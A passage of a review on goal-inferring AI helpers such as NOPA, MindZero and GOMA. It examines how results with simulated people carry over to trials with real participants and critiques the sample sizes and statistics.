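A helper that works well with a simulated person may succeed partly because it shares that person's planner. In Online Watch-And-Help, the helper, NOPA, decides which goals fit the simulated person's actions by using the same planner that controls that person. Apart from some randomness in the planning, NOPA's model of how people pursue goals therefore matches the simulated person by design. Its results in simulation show that it can infer the goals of a person controlled by this planner, but a real person may go about the same task differently.

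### How a detour misleads NOPA

Suppose someone setting the kitchen table walks into the living room to look out of the window before fetching the forks. Suppose also that NOPA has 20 proposals: 12 for setting the kitchen table, five for loading the dishwasher and three for getting snacks. Only the snack plans include a walk to the living room, where the remote control is, so NOPA drops the other 17, including all 12 with the correct goal. All the remaining proposals are for getting snacks, so NOPA gives that goal a probability of 1, and the helper may go to get the chips.

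NOPA can recover by generating new proposals. If the person comes back to the kitchen and takes a fork, which is in none of the snack plans, NOPA discards the last three proposals and the neural network generates 20 new ones. Looking out of the window changed nothing in the apartment, so the detour doesn't affect the new proposals, and the fork is evidence for the true goal. A detour that matched none of the original 20 proposals would have done less harm, because NOPA would have replaced them all immediately.

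The standard formula with β would also have lowered the probability of the true goal during the detour. But that probability would have recovered as the person walked back, just as a step back to the right restored even odds in the corridor example.

NOPA accepts an action that appears anywhere in a predicted plan, so it can often handle a person doing the planned actions in a different order, but not actions unrelated to the task. In MindZero's grid test, the simulated person takes a random action 15% of the time, to imitate human unpredictability. Such a person would complete 15 steps without a random action only about 9% of the time ($0.85^{15}$), so a helper that drops goals as readily as NOPA would often drop the correct one.

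Other helpers have the same advantage in simulation to different degrees. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, the same recipe outlines guide the simulated person and define the valid action sequences from which the robot learned to recognise dishes. MindZero depends less on the planner in its household test, because during training a language model was used to score how well each goal explained the person's actions.

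### Trials in the simulated apartments

Puig and colleagues tested whether NOPA could help real people by replacing the planner with human participants. Ten participants who had never used the system completed 40 trials, based on ten of the test episodes. In each trial, the participant worked alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, a helper that acted on the neural network's top guess, or a helper with a random goal. Participants didn't know which helper they had.

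The helpers ranked in the same order with people as in simulation, as they had in the original Watch-And-Help. NOPA's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the planner on the same episodes (t(9) = 0.87, p = .40). This is encouraging, but ten episodes were enough to detect only a large difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 3.6 times the observed difference, so the true difference could be more than three times as large or in the opposite direction.

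Speedup is also harder to measure with people than with a planner. Having different people do the solo and assisted runs avoids practice effects, but one person may be quicker than the other. Suppose the person doing the solo run needs 120 steps, and the person doing the assisted run would need only 100 alone. If the second person works with a useless helper and still takes 100 steps, the measured speedup is 0.2.

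For MindZero's trial, Zhang and colleagues recruited 12 Johns Hopkins University students, who did four household tasks from the test set in sessions of about an hour. As in simulation, the helpers differed only in the language model that guessed the goal. The table shows the speedup with each model.

| Task | Steps alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 3 | 70 | 23.7% | 37.5% | 38.4% |
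| Task 5 | 47 | −18.5% | 7.6% | 21.6% |
| Task 8 | 47 | 9.2% | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| Task 13 | 114 | −3.9% | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| Average with people | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| Average in simulation | – | 2.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% |

MindZero's average with people is within a point of its average in simulation. The two must be this close partly by luck, since the average with people has a standard error of 6.3 points and covers four tasks, while the average in simulation covers 16 episodes.

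Gemini-3-Flash overtook MindZero when the helpers worked with real people, but Zhang and colleagues report that the difference was not significant (p = .24). That value matches a one-sided paired test on the four task averages. The more usual two-sided test gives about .49, with a 95% interval from 11 points in MindZero's favour to 19 in Gemini's, so the change in ranking means very little.

The benefit of MindZero's training is better supported. MindZero sped people up on all four tasks, while the untrained version of its model slowed them down on two, and the same two-sided test gives p = .03 for the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that MindZero "transfers to real human behavior", which is reasonable for these tasks. Its benefit on other tasks is much less certain. If the four tasks are treated as a sample of household tasks in general, the 95% interval for MindZero's speedup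 runs from about zero to 40%.

Ying and colleagues tested GOMA, the assistant that speaks when it predicts that a fact will change the person's plan. Twelve participants from three universities each did five trials in random order: one alone, one with a silent assistant, one with an assistant that announced the locations of random objects, one with an existing language-model agent called CoELA, and one with GOMA. They could exchange messages with the assistant in a chat box. After each trial with an assistant, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was helpful, understood their goal, communicated usefully, and communicated more than necessary.

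GOMA produced the largest speedup, as it had in simulation, and received the best ratings on all four points. With real people, the assistant that announced random locations lost its slight lead over the silent one, and participants said that it communicated more than necessary. The simulation overestimated this assistant's benefit because it doesn't model how people tire of irrelevant messages.

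CoELA and GOMA inferred goals by the same method, but participants felt that only GOMA understood their goals. CoELA talked about its own progress, such as finding the fork the person had asked for, while GOMA mentioned things the person still needed to find. A test that counts only steps would not measure this difference in perception.

The study was too small to measure speedup precisely. It had three trials in each of 20 scenarios, but a person worked alone in only 12 of the 60 trials. At least eight scenarios therefore had no solo run by a person, so some of the apparent speedup may come from differences in difficulty between scenarios.

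### How much freedom the participants had

A trial with people can expose a bad model of human behaviour only if the people are free to depart from it. MindZero's participants had little reason to do so. Their screen showed the task, their progress towards the goal, the number of steps allowed and a list of every visible object. With their progress in view, they could not forget an item such as the forks for long, and they had no reason to do anything unrelated to the task.

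The goals were also fixed and familiar. GOMA and the assistants that Ying and colleagues compared it with all had access to the set of possible goals in advance. The person MindZero helped always kept to one kind of task and one location. A real person might start setting the kitchen table and then decide to eat in front of the television.

The researchers could defend these restrictions as necessary. A speedup is meaningful only if people do the same task with and without help, and researchers need to know the true goal to check a helper's guess. Participants could still choose their route, the order of the sub-goals and how to respond to the helper. Any of these choices could have made NOPA's predictions wrong, but it still outperformed the other two helpers. This is a good defence of NOPA as a helper for people who stay on task, but not for people who get distracted or change their minds.

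Some newer studies leave the goal more open. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 participants shared control of a robot arm that had no list of possible tasks. Like NOPA, the robot considers several possible goals at once, which it infers with a language model. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) lets a person cook any meal that the ingredients and appliances allow. The person first gives only a loose preference, such as something sweet and healthy, and the robot has to infer the rest from what the person does and says.

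The apartment trials also provide little evidence of how people behave once they get to know a helper. GOMA's participants had one trial with each assistant, and NOPA's did an average of four trials across four conditions. With more time, people might learn to exploit a helper's habits, or lose patience with mistakes they forgave at first.

Studies in Overcooked vary in how long participants play with each agent. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 participants played six rounds, each with a different agent. In *CooT* (2025), 36 participants played eight episodes with each of four agents, which gave them more time to adapt to each one. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, participants repeated one set of tasks three times, which tested whether the robot's store of skills improved with use.

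### Helpers trained with different partners

The apartment trials compare ways of inferring a goal or deciding what to say, not helpers trained with different simulated people. *Habitat 3.0* (2023) compares such helpers in simulated houses, on a simpler task in which a person and a robot have to move two objects to new places. The robot knows both destinations, so it doesn't have to infer a goal, but it must adapt to which object the person takes.

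One robot trained with a single partner that was learning at the same time. Another trained with three planner-driven partners, which moved one or both of the objects. Each robot then worked with ten simulated partners, about two-thirds of them unfamiliar. The robot trained with planners completed 72% of the tasks, compared with 51% for the other robot.

With 30 real people, both robots completed every task. The speedup was 0.34 with the single-partner robot and 0.23 with the planner-trained robot, and the number of steps taken did not differ significantly. People guessed what the robot was trying to do and changed their plans, or moved out of its way. The simulated partners were less responsive, so they made the single-partner robot look far less reliable than it was with people. A shared planner would be expected to cause the opposite error, making a helper look better than it is.

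A simulated person could be more accommodating than Alice, the simulated person in Watch-And-Help. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a language model plays someone whose robot sometimes acts unprompted. If the robot puts the laptop on the sofa when the person had planned to put it on the desk, the person may correct the robot, go along with it or skip the planned step. Alice would have moved the laptop to the desk.

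People's ability to adapt may also explain why theory of mind can help an agent more with simulated partners than with real people. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a language-model agent for an Overcooked-style burger kitchen, with an optional module that inferred its partner's habits. Paired with a fixed, rule-based partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without. In a study with 68 people, the module made no significant difference to scores, although players felt the agent understood them better when it had the module. Among players who could not exchange messages with the agent, the average best score was 181 with the module and 177 without.

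However, the contrast is weaker than it looks. The module's advantage with the rule-based partner may be chance, because each version played only ten games with that partner and the spread of scores gives a p-value of about .12. Those scores are also averages over all games, whereas the human scores count each player's best of three.

The benefit of training a helper with one simulated person can shrink even when it is tested with another simulated person. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to advise a simulated novice cook, played by Gemini 3.7 Flash. Training raised the share of tasks finished in time by 8.9 percentage points on new scenarios with the same simulated novice, but by only 3.3 points in a separate evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the novice. The assistant may therefore have learned partly how to advise one particular language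 model, though the two evaluations may have differed in other ways.

Zheng and colleagues also found that their automatic ratings of the assistants' conversation agreed with real participants' preferences 78.5% of the time. This supports the ratings but doesn't show that the simulated cooks behave like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which is about software agents, treats these as separate problems. Simulated users may behave differently from people, and automatic scores may miss what people value. Both occurred in GOMA's trial. People ignored the irrelevant messages that the simulated person listened to, and they cared about being understood, which a count of steps doesn't measure.

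Researchers have checked the behaviour of the simulated people used by He and colleagues more directly. Participants could recognise the same simulated person across different activities, and they matched behaviour to personality descriptions more often than would be expected by chance. The checks also compared the simulated people's intentions with those that real people reported over several days. These checks make the simulated people more credible, but a robot's advice or timing could still annoy a real person with the same routine.

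### Physical robots

NOPA, MindZero and GOMA have helped people only in simulated apartments. Puig and colleagues name real robots as a next step, as do Ying and colleagues. One problem for those robots will be the time they take to choose each action, which the speedups in all three trials leave out because they were measured in steps.

Zheng and colleagues' simulation accounts for this. In its household tasks, a step lasts 1.2 seconds, about the time it takes to walk a metre, and the simulated person carries on while the assistant prepares its answer. Advice that takes six seconds to prepare therefore arrives five steps late. In their tests, the person had often made a mistake before the advice meant to prevent it arrived.

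A real robot can save people effort by inferring their intentions. In *Assistron* (2026), 17 novices used a joystick and spoken commands to have a robot rearrange objects to match a picture. The robot didn't have the picture, so it had to keep inferring what the person wanted to do next. Its assistance halved the time people spent actively controlling it, compared with using the joystick alone. But the participants were operating the robot rather than working alongside it, so this doesn't show that a household helper would help more than it got in the way.

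The closest physical test of Bayesian Delegation is the cooking demonstration in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, in which one of the researchers was the human cook. The second dish, after the smoothie, was a parfait with nuts and chocolate. The robot using Bayesian Delegation mistakenly fetched tomato, cucumber and onion, and the pair took ten extra steps. The robot that steered the cook towards choices that would reveal the goal mistakenly fetched strawberries and blueberries for a different parfait, but the pair took only three extra steps. The cook had to describe each action aloud so that the robot could follow, and never changed the dish. Ghose and colleagues present the two meals as a proof of concept. Because the cook was a researcher who knew how the robot worked, the demonstration is poor evidence of how well a newcomer would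 work with it.
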